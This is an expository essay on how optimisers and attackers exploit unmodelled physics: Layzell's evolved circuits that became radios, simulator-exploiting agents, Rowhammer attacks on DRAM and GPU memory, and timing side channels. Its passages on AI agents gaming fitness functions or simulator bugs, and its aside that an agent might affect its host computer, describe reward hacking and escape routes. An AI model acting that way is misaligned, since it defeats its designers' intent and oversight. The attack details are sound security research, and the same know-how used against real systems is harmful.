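A receiver of this kind needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, so that it draws almost no current from the aerial. A short piece of metal picks up so little energy that an ordinary input would reduce its voltage to almost zero. The copper tracks on the motherboard served as the aerial. They led to an open switch, which a circuit diagram would show as no connection but which in practice had an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. The behaviour of many of the circuits that failed to oscillate confirmed this sensitivity. Their output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close, stayed up while the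 hand was there, and fell if the person was earthed.

This result depended on both the scoring formula and the PCs in the room. The formula rewarded amplitude whatever its source, so a circuit that merely amplified noise could outscore its rivals and leave offspring. It also measured steadiness over only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, so a signal that wandered over longer periods could still look stable. An amplifier would have gained little from either weakness without a signal to amplify, and the PCs supplied one that was good enough.

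Either gap would have been easy to close once known. A longer measurement would have shown that the frequency wandered, and a metal enclosure would have kept out most of the signal. Removing the credit for noise would have done more harm, because the search needed it to get started. As with Thompson's circuit, the general effect was familiar, but nobody foresaw this use of it. Layzell had guarded against pick-up from the mains but had not done the same for the computers.

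Writers on AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, often cite the radio as an example, and retellings tend to simplify it. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), for instance, attributes the strange behaviour to a single circuit, while Bird and Layzell describe several. Bird and Layzell also state their diagnosis somewhat cautiously ("It seems that some circuits had amplified radio signals").

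### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of switching

Layzell had seen lab equipment become part of an evolved circuit before, when he evolved a NOT gate (an inverter) from two transistors. For about 2,000 generations the search found nothing that worked reliably, and then it reached near-perfect scores within 50 more. The winning circuit had no connection to the 0-volt supply line, so in theory it should not have worked. Current was reaching 0 volts through the 10-million-ohm input resistance of the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working.

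This dependence was strange but robust. The gate scored almost the same when Layzell fitted other transistors. It also worked in the SPICE circuit simulator once the simulation included a resistor to represent the oscilloscope.

Some of the evolved oscillators ran well until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Despite good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains, the tiny disturbance in supply voltage at that moment stopped them. When the researchers loaded such a circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off. However, it failed to start if the computer set the same switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suggest that the oscillation depended on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only one sequence of switching produced.

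A list of closed switches therefore does not fully describe such a circuit. Two copies with identical connections can behave differently because they started under different conditions, and the bit string that the algorithm evolves does not include those conditions.

### Whether a simulation could have found the radio

Bird and Layzell use the radio to argue that a simulation cannot, in practice, evolve a new kind of sensor. Their biological example is the small bones of the mammalian ear. In fish, the counterpart of these bones supported the gills and later propped up the jaw. No one could predict from a gill support that it would become part of an ear, but bone carries vibrations, and selection could build on that.

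A programmer writing a simulation has to specify how each stimulus changes the state of each sensor, and has to leave out every part of the environment that seems irrelevant to keep the run time manageable. An evolving population can then use only the interactions already in the program. A simulation of Layzell's experiment would have included transistors and switches but not the PCs across the room, because nobody would have thought they were relevant. On this view, new sensors can evolve only in a physical device whose parts have no fixed role and respond to many kinds of influence.

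Bird and Layzell count the radio as only the second device to acquire a sensor in this way. Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), grew the first, an electrochemical "ear", and presented it at a symposium in 1958. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, by Bird and Di Paolo, quotes Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer, who dated the night he and Pask grew the ear to 1956 or 1957.

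The apparatus was a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with small platinum electrodes and a limited supply of current. Iron threads grow between the electrodes where the most current flows. Because a thread conducts better than the solution, it draws more current and keeps growing, while threads that carry none dissolve. Pask rewarded the system by raising the current supply, which let more thread grow, without specifying what form the growth should take. The threads are also sensitive to vibration, temperature, chemistry and magnetic fields, so rewarding a response to sound favoured structures that responded to it. After about half a day of training, a dish could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Pask grew others that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

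Pask and Beer decided that the dish should respond to sound and left open only how it would do so, whereas nobody intended Layzell's circuits to respond to radio. The radio is therefore better evidence that a search can find an input its designers never considered, though the ear did something more useful. Neither device led to much further research. *Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for robots whose sensors evolve during use, finds that little has followed the work of Pask and Thompson.

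Agents that exploit bugs in simulators look like a counterexample to Bird and Layzell's argument. If a physics simulator pushes overlapping objects apart too hard, a simulated robot may learn to jam its foot into the floor and be thrown across the room, which its programmer never intended. Koza's unbuildable circuits similarly exploited SPICE.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. One category covers models that break the intended constraints of their training environment and do things the developers had thought impossible. They conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Because the cases were selected for being surprising, the collection can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that it occurs well beyond evolutionary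 search.

Simulator exploits show that a simulation can produce results its author did not foresee, because an author writes the rules without knowing everything that follows from them. The argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. A simulated robot, however clever, cannot detect the PC across the room, because nothing in the program varies with the PC's emissions.

An intermediate case is Thompson and Wasshuber's simulation work on single-electron transistors, described in *Evolution in Materio* (Harding, Miller and Rietman, 2006). Such simulations typically assume a temperature of absolute zero, but Thompson and Wasshuber assumed about a third of a degree above it, warm enough for thermal noise to disturb the transistors. Evolution used the noise to build a logic gate, which was possible only because the researchers had included noise in the model.

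Even the narrower version assumes that the simulated agent cannot affect the computer running the simulation, which is a physical device with hidden affordances of its own.

### Conrad's price for programmability

Digital design removes the conditions that Bird and Layzell set for new sensors. A logic gate has one role and, as far as possible, responds only to its inputs. Michael Conrad, a computer scientist at Wayne State University, held that restricting components in this way involves a general trade-off. *Conformation-Based Computing* (Conrad and Zauner, 2003) states the principle that a highly programmable system cannot also be highly efficient and easy to adapt by evolution.

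The argument about efficiency counts interactions. In a physical system of $n$ components, every component can in principle influence every other, which allows up to about $n^2$ interactions. To be programmable, a machine has to follow a short, fixed user manual, so each component must behave the same way however many others the designer adds. That is possible only if each accepts a fixed number of inputs, $C$. The machine can then use at most $Cn$ interactions, and the usable fraction is

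$$\frac{Cn}{n^2}=\frac{C}{n}$$

With two inputs per component, a machine with a thousand components uses 0.2% of the possible interactions, and one with a million uses 0.0002%. If only $K$ of the $n$ components can be active at once, as in a machine that works one step at a time, the fraction falls to $K/n^2$.

The argument about adaptability is that evolution needs changes with slight effects, and few changes to a program have them. A program is a compressed description of a much larger table of inputs and outputs, so altering one bit of it usually alters many entries in the table. Conrad and Zauner accept that a programmable machine could simulate a system in which more changes have slight effects, but only by using extra computation.

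Engineers use extra components to make transistor amplifiers tolerate variation between individual transistors. One common transistor, the BC109, has a typical gain of 350, but individual specimens range from 200 to 800. According to Layzell's 1998 report, an engineer who knows the gain of a particular specimen can build an amplifier around it with two resistors, but the amplifier will fail if someone substitutes another BC109. The standard design works with any specimen above a minimum gain but needs about four times as many external components.

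The $C/n$ calculation is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes every possible interaction, useful or not. It would include the thrown pebble's pull on the moon, for example. Zauner (2005), in *From Prescriptive Programming of Solid-State Devices to Orchestrated Self-organisation of Informed Matter*, leaves open whether the behaviours that programming cannot reach would be of practical use. Zauner adds that giving up programmability does not by itself let people obtain more behaviours from a device, since somebody has to train it and training takes time. The trade-off is therefore a reason to expect unused physical behaviour in any programmable machine, but it does not show how useful that behaviour would be.

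### Liquid crystal, polymer threads and unclocked gates

If evolution can use the physics of a chip that engineers built for logic, it might work better with other materials. Harding and colleagues tested this idea on liquid crystal, the substance in flat displays, whose molecules change their alignment under a voltage. They connected an ordinary display to an evolvable motherboard and let a genetic algorithm choose where to apply voltages, how large to make them and where to read the result. They evolved a tone discriminator, as Thompson had. Harding, Miller and Rietman's position paper *Evolution in Materio* adds robot control. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023) reports that other researchers have evolved a disordered network of dopant atoms, the impurities that make a semiconductor conduct, to classify digits.

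In *Chemical control for the morphogenesis of conducting polymer dendrites in water*, Baron, Scholaert and colleagues (2025) study a modern relative of Pask's threads, branching polymer fibres that grow in water under changing voltages. The voltages shape the fibres, and the shape determines how they filter an electrical signal.

Physical neural networks can also use unmodelled physics, because they compute with a device's own dynamics where a conventional network uses arithmetic. One way to train such a network is to run each candidate on the device. Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Using Evolutionary Computation to Optimize Task Performance of Unclocked, Recurrent Boolean Circuits*, did this with 100 logic elements on an FPGA, wired in loops without a clock. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes tiny adjustments to a network to reduce its errors, so it does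 not work on elements that compute discrete logic. The researchers instead evolved the elements' logic functions over 10,000 generations, which took several hours.

The network had to recognise handwritten digits, each reduced to 32 bits. Before evolution, a random network with a trained classifier reading its outputs got about 31% right. After evolution, accuracy was almost 60%, and the classifier made little difference. A conventional neural network reaches about 87% on the same reduced images. The evolved network handled more than three million images a second. In a separate test, another network learned to repeat a stream of bits with a delay of three places. It had no memory cells and held the bits in the capacitance and signal delays of the hardware, which resembles how Thompson's circuit seems to have timed its pulses.

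### Why engineers rarely use it

Layzell had already identified most of the obstacles in a 1998 report. Commercial chips tolerate temperature changes of about 60 °C in either direction, compared with 5 °C for the tone discriminator. The longest string that had produced a useful physical circuit was 3,500 bits, while using the whole of Thompson's chip would take roughly 200,000. Layzell thought the main difficulty with a problem complex enough to need the whole chip would be writing a fitness function. The radio shows how a fitness function can go wrong even when the task is to produce a single steady tone.

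Equipment has also been scarce. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues note in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020) that researchers have built only a few chips for evolving circuits from transistors, and that most are over ten years old and depend on outdated software. They connected one of these chips to a simulated robot, evolved circuits that steered it using a poor-quality camera, and then moved the circuits to a real robot without loss of performance. They also evolved circuits that worked in several areas of the chip, which addresses part of the copying problem.

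Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026) object in *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* that evolutionary search must be run in full for every new circuit, and that the computation it needs grows steeply with circuit size. They instead train a neural network once to configure logic gates, then apply it to many circuits. The network can also repair circuits after faults, but it is not yet a practical design tool. On undamaged circuits, it averaged 96% accuracy at adding two six-bit numbers and 84% at multiplying them. However, the gates settle into ordinary digital logic, so engineers can formally verify the result. Formal verification requires a description of everything the circuit's behaviour depends on, which nobody has for Layzell's oscillators.

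## Rowhammer and the electrical coupling of memory rows

Computer memory, unlike Layzell's oscillators, comes with detailed specifications, and manufacturers test the chips before selling them. Yet in 2014 researchers showed that, in most of the memory modules they tested, a program could change data in one part of the memory by repeatedly reading from another, a behaviour not included in the specifications. This effect, called Rowhammer, occurs because neighbouring rows of memory cells disturb each other electrically. Security researchers have since used it to take over computers, and they have found ways around the main defences manufacturers have built into their products.

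### How a memory cell keeps its data

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the usual main memory of computers, stores each bit in a cell made of a capacitor, which holds electric charge, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip or cuts it off. The bit's value depends on whether the capacitor is full or empty. The cells form a grid, with a wire called the wordline along each row and one called the bitline down each column.

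*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) explains that reading even a single bit involves a whole row. The chip opens, or activates, the row by raising the voltage on its wordline. This switches on every transistor in the row and connects the capacitors to the bitlines. The charge flows to a strip of amplifiers called the row buffer, which detects the values and immediately writes them back into the cells at full strength. While the row stays open, further reads come from the row buffer. To open a different row that shares the buffer, the chip must first close this one by lowering its wordline. The chip can open the same row about once every 50 nanoseconds.

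Capacitors leak, so a charged cell eventually loses its data. The standard for DDR3, the generation of DRAM then in use, guarantees that a cell will hold its value for at least 64 milliseconds. The memory controller, which sends commands to the memory, therefore has every row refreshed once every 64 milliseconds. A refresh is electrically the same as opening the row, since the row buffer reads the weakened charge and restores it.

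Programmers don't need to know any of this. In their design model, which Kim and colleagues state explicitly, a read does not change any data, and a write changes data only at its intended address.

### Opening a row 139,000 times

Each time a wordline's voltage rises and falls, it slightly disturbs the rows beside it, and some cells there leak charge faster. One disturbance does no harm, but the effects add up until the next refresh. If a cell has lost too much charge by then, the row buffer reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength.

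The number of disturbances that fit into one window is

$$\frac{64\text{ ms}}{50\text{ ns}} = 1{,}280{,}000$$

In three of the worst-affected modules, Kim and colleagues measured how many times they could open a row before a bit flipped in a neighboring row. The first errors appeared after 139,000, 155,000 and 284,000 openings. At 50 nanoseconds each, 139,000 openings take about 7 milliseconds, so a program could open a row about nine times that many times in the standard 64 milliseconds between refreshes.

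The researchers tested 129 modules from the three major manufacturers, using FPGA boards that gave them control over every command sent to the memory. They found errors in 110 modules, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. The oldest affected module dated from 2010, and most of the 19 modules without errors were among the oldest from their manufacturers. In the worst cases, one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

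They also ran a program with no special privileges on four computers. On one Intel machine it flipped almost 23,000 bits over two runs, and on an AMD machine that accessed memory half as fast it flipped 59. A control program that repeatedly read a single row without closing it flipped none, which suggested that opening and closing rows caused the flips.

The researchers found almost all the errors in the rows next to the one they hammered, and the cells that failed had nearly always lost charge. The hammered row was safe because each opening also refreshed it. Raising the temperature by 20 °C changed the number of errors by about 10% at most, although it would cut the time an undisturbed cell holds its charge to little more than a quarter. Of the approximately one million leakiest cells the researchers identified in each of the three modules, no more than 700 were vulnerable to hammering.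 A maker who screened chips only for leaky cells would therefore have missed nearly all the vulnerable ones.

Without taking chips apart, Kim and colleagues could only propose how the disturbance reaches a neighbouring cell. They suggested three mechanisms:

- A changing voltage on one wordline may induce a small voltage on the next, which briefly half-opens the transistors there and lets charge escape.
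- Unintended conducting bridges may link wires or capacitors that should be separate, and switching a wordline may speed up the flow across them.
- Switching may drive energetic electrons, called hot carriers, into neighbouring rows, where they alter the stored charge or make the transistors leakier.

One manufacturer confirmed to the researchers that all three were potential causes. Mutlu and Kim's *RowHammer*, a review of the field, reports that at least two manufacturers had confirmed this by 2019. The physics is still not completely explained, but Thompson and Layzell could establish far less about how their circuit measured time.

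### What the makers already knew

Memory makers had known since the Intel 1103, the first DRAM chip sold commercially, that cells can disturb each other. They responded by isolating cells better and screening chips after production. One screening test, called the "hammer", writes to each cell a thousand times and checks that the neighbours keep their data, but the modules in the 2014 study failed only after more than a hundred times as many accesses.

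The specific fault was also known before Kim and colleagues' study. Intel filed patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012, but the first became public only in January 2014, while the paper was under review. A test-equipment company had mentioned the phenomenon in 2013.

Rowhammer was therefore unmodelled, since neither of the programmer's two rules allows for it, but engineers had foreseen both the general effect and this form of it. Nobody had publicly shown that the makers' precautions no longer worked on most newer modules, or that an ordinary program could trigger the fault. Smaller cells hold less charge and sit closer together, so a disturbance that earlier chips could tolerate had become large enough to corrupt data.

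Kim and colleagues also warned that "with some engineering effort" someone could turn their program into an attack that corrupts other programs, crashes the computer or perhaps takes control of it, but they left that work to others.

### From a flipped bit to control of the computer

About a year later, in 2015, Seaborn and Dullien, writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, described two working attacks on laptops with vulnerable memory.

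The more powerful attack defeated the mechanism that keeps programs apart. Each program uses its own set of addresses, which the operating system's page tables translate into locations in physical memory. A program can reach only the locations its page tables list, and it cannot edit those tables. But the tables are stored in DRAM, so hammering can flip a bit in one of them. If the changed entry points to another of the program's page tables, the program can write to that table. It can then give itself access to all of physical memory, including the parts that hold the operating system.

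The same memory cells tend to fail in each Rowhammer attempt, so an attacker can look for a cell whose failure would be useful before relying on it. In the 2014 tests, about three-quarters of the vulnerable cells failed in all ten repetitions.

The second attack escaped from Native Client, a Google system that let a web browser run untrusted programs in a confined area called a sandbox. Native Client checked a program's instructions before running them and refused any that might be unsafe. A flipped bit could turn a safe instruction into an unsafe one after the check. The check was sound as long as memory changed only when something wrote to it, an assumption that formal proofs about software usually share. Google responded by forbidding an instruction that made hammering easy. That protected Native Client, but an operating system cannot disable the instruction for ordinary programs.

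Other researchers soon found further targets. In one attack that Mutlu and Kim describe, two customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical computer) hold identical pages of data, and the host saves space by storing only one copy. The host normally makes a separate copy when either customer writes to the page. Hammering changes the page without writing to it, so the host makes no separate copy and the victim goes on using the corrupted page. The attack weakened a cryptographic key that protected remote logins.

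The electrical fault produces only an occasional wrong bit, so all these attacks needed a person who understood a second system well enough to know where a wrong bit would do the most damage. Thompson's evolutionary search needed no such knowledge, because its fitness function rewarded every small step towards the goal.

### Refreshing the neighbours at random

Kim and colleagues found that refreshing all the memory more often prevents Rowhammer errors if the interval is short enough, but one of the worst modules needed a refresh every 8.2 milliseconds. The memory would then spend 11% to 35% of its time on refreshes, compared with 1.4% to 4.5% at the normal rate. Retiring the vulnerable cells would be impractical where every row has some. A counter for each row could show which neighbours to refresh, but the researchers judged this too expensive for a system with millions of rows.

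They proposed a random method instead, called PARA, for probabilistic adjacent row activation. Whenever the memory controller closes a row, there is a small probability $p$ that it also opens, and so refreshes, one of the two adjacent rows, choosing between them evenly. A particular neighbour therefore has a chance of $p/2$ of a refresh each time. The probability that it gets none while an attacker opens the row $N$ times is

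$$\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)^N$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $N = 100{,}000$, the neighbour gets 50 refreshes on average, and the probability that it gets none is about $2\times10^{-22}$. An attacker who tried in every 64-millisecond window for a year would make about 490 million attempts, and the chance that any of them succeeded would be roughly $9\times10^{-14}$. In simulations with $p$ five times higher, to allow for rows with more than two neighbours, programs ran only 0.2% slower on average.

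PARA limits the damage even when no one knows which physical mechanism is responsible or which cells are vulnerable. It does depend on knowing which rows are adjacent and how many times a row can be opened before cells in the adjacent rows fail. Manufacturers often move faulty rows to spare locations, so the researchers urged them to disclose how row addresses correspond to physical positions.

*RowPress* (Luo, Olgun and colleagues, 2023) cites measurements showing that the number of row openings needed to cause an error fell 14-fold in less than a decade, which would lower the threshold from 139,000 to about 10,000. At that threshold, PARA with $p = 0.001$ would fail to refresh a neighbouring row with a probability of about 1 in 150 per window, so an attacker could expect to succeed in roughly ten seconds. Raising $p$ to 0.01 would restore the original level of safety but would require ten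 times as many extra refreshes. The formula remains correct, but its guarantee depends on an up-to-date measurement of the chips.

Mutlu and Kim reported in 2019 that manufacturers were adopting variants of PARA. But many chips in DDR4, the next generation of DRAM, relied on a different method.

### Tracking a few rows

That method, target row refresh (TRR), is built into the memory chip itself. The chip tracks a small number of frequently opened rows and gives their neighbours extra refreshes. TRR needs little extra hardware because it does not keep a counter for every row, but an attacker can exploit this by filling the tracker with decoy rows and hammering others that it is not following. Two automated search tools, TRRespass and Blacksmith, found ways past these trackers even though manufacturers kept the details secret.

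Google says in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* that these trackers are not random enough, so someone who works out how a tracker chooses its rows can arrange accesses to evade it. PARA has no such pattern to discover because it makes each decision independently of earlier ones.

### Holding a row open

In 2023 Luo and colleagues showed that keeping a row open for longer than usual can also disturb a neighbouring row, an effect they named RowPress. In tests of 164 DDR4 chips at 80 °C, a row that stayed open for 7.8 microseconds at a time caused errors after about one-eighteenth as many openings, on average, as conventional hammering needed. At 70.2 microseconds, the longest the standard allows, the average reduction was 159-fold. In some chips a single 30-millisecond opening was enough to cause errors, but a computer that follows the standard would never keep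 a row open that long.

RowPress appears to have a different physical cause from hammering. Fewer than 0.013% of the cells that failed under RowPress also failed under hammering. A test in the 2014 study, in which a program read a row many times while it stayed open, produced no errors in three DDR3 modules. That result was sound for the modules and conditions tested, but it did not show that holding a row open was harmless in general.

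As with Rowhammer, manufacturers had noticed the effect before academic researchers did. Micron had described it in two patents under the name "RAS Clobber", and Samsung published its own account while Luo and colleagues' paper was under review. Luo and colleagues added measurements of memory from all three major manufacturers. They also showed that an ordinary program on a real computer could flip bits by holding rows open, even though the memory's built-in protection stopped conventional hammering.

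Defences that only count how often a row is opened underestimate this kind of disturbance, which also depends on how long the row stays open each time. Luo and colleagues suggest limiting that time and setting existing defences to act after fewer openings. Adapting PARA in this way slowed programs by a further 3.6% on average.

*ColumnDisturb* (2025) demonstrates another disturbance, which travels along the bitlines instead of between adjacent wordlines. Opening one row repeatedly, or keeping it open, can flip bits in as many as 3,072 rows that share its columns. PARA refreshes only the nearest rows, so it would leave most of these unprotected. The discoveries have therefore changed two of PARA's assumptions, first how many openings a cell can withstand and then which rows count as neighbours.

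### DDR5 falls in under two minutes

DDR5, the successor to DDR4, seemed more secure because attacks that worked on older memory mostly failed against it. In *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, Jattke (2025) measured two DDR5 devices and found their cells about as vulnerable to disturbance as DDR4 cells, so the improvement must have come from the defences around the cells. Jattke also found that none of the three Intel and AMD processors tested used an optional DDR5 feature that lets the memory controller help the memory chip protect itself.

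The trackers in DDR5 chips leave fewer gaps than those in DDR4, and the gaps are spread over many refresh intervals. To use them, an attack has to stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes, which earlier attacks failed to do. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices tested. On an ordinary computer with default settings, it gave the attacker full administrator control in as little as 109 seconds.

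All 15 devices came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, because working out how each maker's tracker behaves takes a lot of effort. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that the researchers warned against assuming other brands are safe. They found that tripling the refresh rate stops the attack, with an overhead of 8.4%.

Marazzi and colleagues conclude that secure memory will need a counter for every row, which Kim and colleagues had considered too expensive in 2014. Google worked with the memory industry's standards body on such a scheme, called per-row activation counting (PRAC). The chip counts exactly how many times each row is opened and alerts the rest of the system when a count gets too high, so an attacker cannot hide a row from it. PRAC is an approved standard, but DDR5 computers already in use did not support it when Google described the Phoenix results.

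### Graphics cards and error correction

Graphics processors (GPUs), which also run most large AI models, have their own memory, and for a decade nobody had publicly shown a successful Rowhammer attack on it. *GPUHammer* (2025) explains that GPU memory is harder to attack because it refreshes its rows more often, at least every 32 milliseconds, and each access takes almost four times as long as on an ordinary processor. A single sequence of accesses is therefore too slow to flip bits. The researchers flipped bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, by running many accesses in parallel.

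The first attack flipped few bits. A single flip was still enough to reduce an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

Three further attacks followed in 2026. Two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, came from independent teams and used bit flips in GPU memory to gain control of the host computer's main memory. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), they work only on computers with a disabled IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. The third, GPUBreach, works with the IOMMU enabled. It combines bit flips with newly discovered errors in NVIDIA's driver software, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*.

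All these attacks opened their decoy rows as often as the damaging rows, which wasted much of the available time. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to spend more of that time on the damaging rows. They had to work out how the GPU merges repeated requests, since merged requests open a row only once. They also discovered that the memory's protective refreshes come about once every 72 refresh intervals, whereas earlier work had assumed one in every interval. The table shows the effect on the number of errors with error correction switched off.

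| Attack | Graphics card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

Lin and colleagues hammered four banks (blocks of rows) on each card and scaled up the results. They report an increase of up to 23,500 times over GPUHammer, but that figure compares two different cards. On the A6000 alone, the increase is about 7,200 times. By either figure, GPU memory now looks nearly as vulnerable as DDR4, where the best attack has produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

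The increase matters because NVIDIA's main recommended defence was error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with each block of data. The hardware uses these to correct one wrong bit in a block, or to detect two wrong bits, which it cannot repair. Three wrong bits can produce the same check result as a single error elsewhere in the block. The hardware then flips a correct bit, leaving four wrong bits and giving no warning.

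Kim and colleagues had warned about this in 2014, after finding more than 2,000 blocks in one module with at least three vulnerable bits. On GPUs, however, errors had been so rare that two or three almost never fell in the same block. Using GPUThor, Lin and colleagues produced multiple errors in the same block. On an A6000 with ECC switched on, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption, in four banks.

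Each detected error crashes every program on the card and forces a reset. The attack caused about one such error an hour. If each reset takes about 20 minutes, as it can in a cloud data centre, the card is unavailable for more than a fifth of the time. The attack also gained administrator control of the host computer with ECC on. Undetected corruption made this possible even with the IOMMU enabled. With the IOMMU disabled, detected errors could also be used, because programs can keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops them. Finding suitable bits took about four days, after which the attack gained full access to memory in under two minutes.

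Lin and colleagues saw no flips when they tested GPUThor on cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6. They informed NVIDIA in April 2026, and CyberInsider (2026) reports that they kept the work confidential until NVIDIA updated its guidance in August. They suggest stronger error correction and per-row activation counting as better defences, but note that nobody has yet measured the overhead of many hardware defences on a GPU.

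### Evidence of use in real attacks

The takeovers described here are all demonstrations by researchers, and none of the works describing them reports a victim outside the laboratory. In 2015 Seaborn and Dullien knew of no application in Google's Chrome Web Store that used their sandbox attack. Enoch Root (2026), in an article on *GPUThor* for the security company Kaspersky, calls compromising a server through its graphics card a complex and largely theoretical attack. Google paid the discoverers of GPUBreach $600, while serious flaws in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000. From this, heise online infers that Google does not consider the danger particularly high.

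Most studies have also tested few modules, often under favourable conditions. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2025) recommends using larger samples and clearly distinguishing attacks that work in real-world conditions from theoretical ones.

*FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure how many computers in ordinary use are vulnerable to Rowhammer. Its automated test produced 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers, and 126 of those sets (12.5%) contained bit flips. The computers were not a random sample, because volunteers ran the test and many of them were recruited at a hacker conference. *Rowhammer in the Wild* (2025), a talk on the results by Heckel, Adamsky and Gruss, describes the figure as a lower bound. On about half the computers, the most effective tools could not run properly, often because the software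 could not determine how addresses correspond to rows. The same problem would hinder someone attacking many unfamiliar computers at once, although an attacker targeting a single known model could solve it in advance.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. A computer without ECC keeps no record of flipped bits, and its owner could easily mistake a failed attack for an ordinary crash. A sudden rise in errors corrected by ECC may indicate hammering, but on the NVIDIA cards that Lin and colleagues tested, the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising.

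## Spectre and other leaks through timing

In a timing attack, the attacker measures how long a computation takes and infers from that what data the computer was working on. Unlike Rowhammer, which lets a program change data it should not be able to touch, a timing attack changes no data. Timing is a side channel, an effect through which a system unintentionally reveals data. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that timing can reveal an entire secret key. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, which use timing to read protected memory and together affected billions of devices.

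### A secret bit that costs one multiplication

Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* deals with widely used forms of cryptography in which a computer raises a number $y$ to a secret power $x$ and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a public number $n$. An eavesdropper can see $y$ but not $x$.

A simple method works through the bits of $x$ from left to right, starting with a running value of 1. If the bit is 1, the computer multiplies the running value by $y$. If the bit is 0, it skips that step. Then it squares the result and moves on, stopping before the final squaring. Two small exponents show what a single bit does to the running time:

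- For $x = 5$, or 101 in binary, the running value goes $1 \to y \to y^2 \to y^4 \to y^5$.
- For $x = 7$, or 111 in binary, it goes $1 \to y \to y^2 \to y^3 \to y^6 \to y^7$.

The middle bit requires one extra multiplication. Real keys involve very long numbers, and Kocher measured an average of 1,168 microseconds per multiplication on a 120 MHz Pentium. At that speed, the second calculation would take over a millisecond longer than the first.

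The total time shows roughly how many bits are 1, but not which ones. To find them, Kocher used the fact that the time a multiplication takes depends on the numbers being multiplied. An attacker who already knows the first few bits can compute the running value for each $y$ and predict how long the next multiplication would take. Suppose the prediction is 1,180 microseconds for one group of messages and 1,156 for another. If the next bit is 1, the first group will take 24 microseconds longer on average. If it is 0, the computer skips the multiplication and that difference disappears. The attacker can therefore determine the bit and move on to the next.

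A single timing cannot show a difference of 24 microseconds, because the whole computation took about 420 milliseconds and typically varied by 235 microseconds. Kocher's attack therefore compares variances over many messages. It treats the total time $T$ as a sum,

$$T = e + \sum_{i=0}^{w-1} t_i$$

where $w$ is the number of bits, $t_i$ is the time spent on bit $i$, and $e$ covers measurement error and overhead. The attacker subtracts the predicted times from each measured total. A correct prediction removes one source of variation, so the variance of what remains falls. After a wrong guess, the predictions have nothing to do with the real times, and subtracting them raises the variance. Kocher calculated that 250 timings would identify the better guess about 84% of the time, and the tests did slightly better. Mistakes also reveal themselves, because later predictions stop matching.

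Always performing the multiplication does not help, because the squarings and later steps still vary in duration. Adding random delays only forces the attacker to collect more timings. Kocher's preferred defence, blinding, multiplies $y$ by a secret random number beforehand and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker can no longer predict how long each step will take. It adds at most four operations to the roughly 352 in the software Kocher timed, an increase of about 1%.

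The principle is older than Kocher's attack. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1970s attack on TENEX, an operating system that compared passwords one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. Anyone who could detect how far the comparison had got could guess each character separately. For a password of eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

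### Caches and guesses

Kocher's list of reasons why running times vary included "RAM cache hits". A cache is a small, fast memory on the processor chip that keeps copies of recently used data. A read is a hit if the data is in the cache, and a miss if the processor has to fetch it from slower memory. Fogh (2017), in *Negative Result*, gives typical times of about 5 clock cycles for a hit in the fastest cache and 200 for a read from main memory. At 3 billion cycles a second, those are about 1.7 and 67 nanoseconds.

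A program can tell a cache hit from a miss by timing the read, and programs on the same processor often share caches. An attacker can therefore clear a shared piece of data from the cache, wait while another program runs, and then time a read of that data. A fast read means the other program used the data in the meantime.

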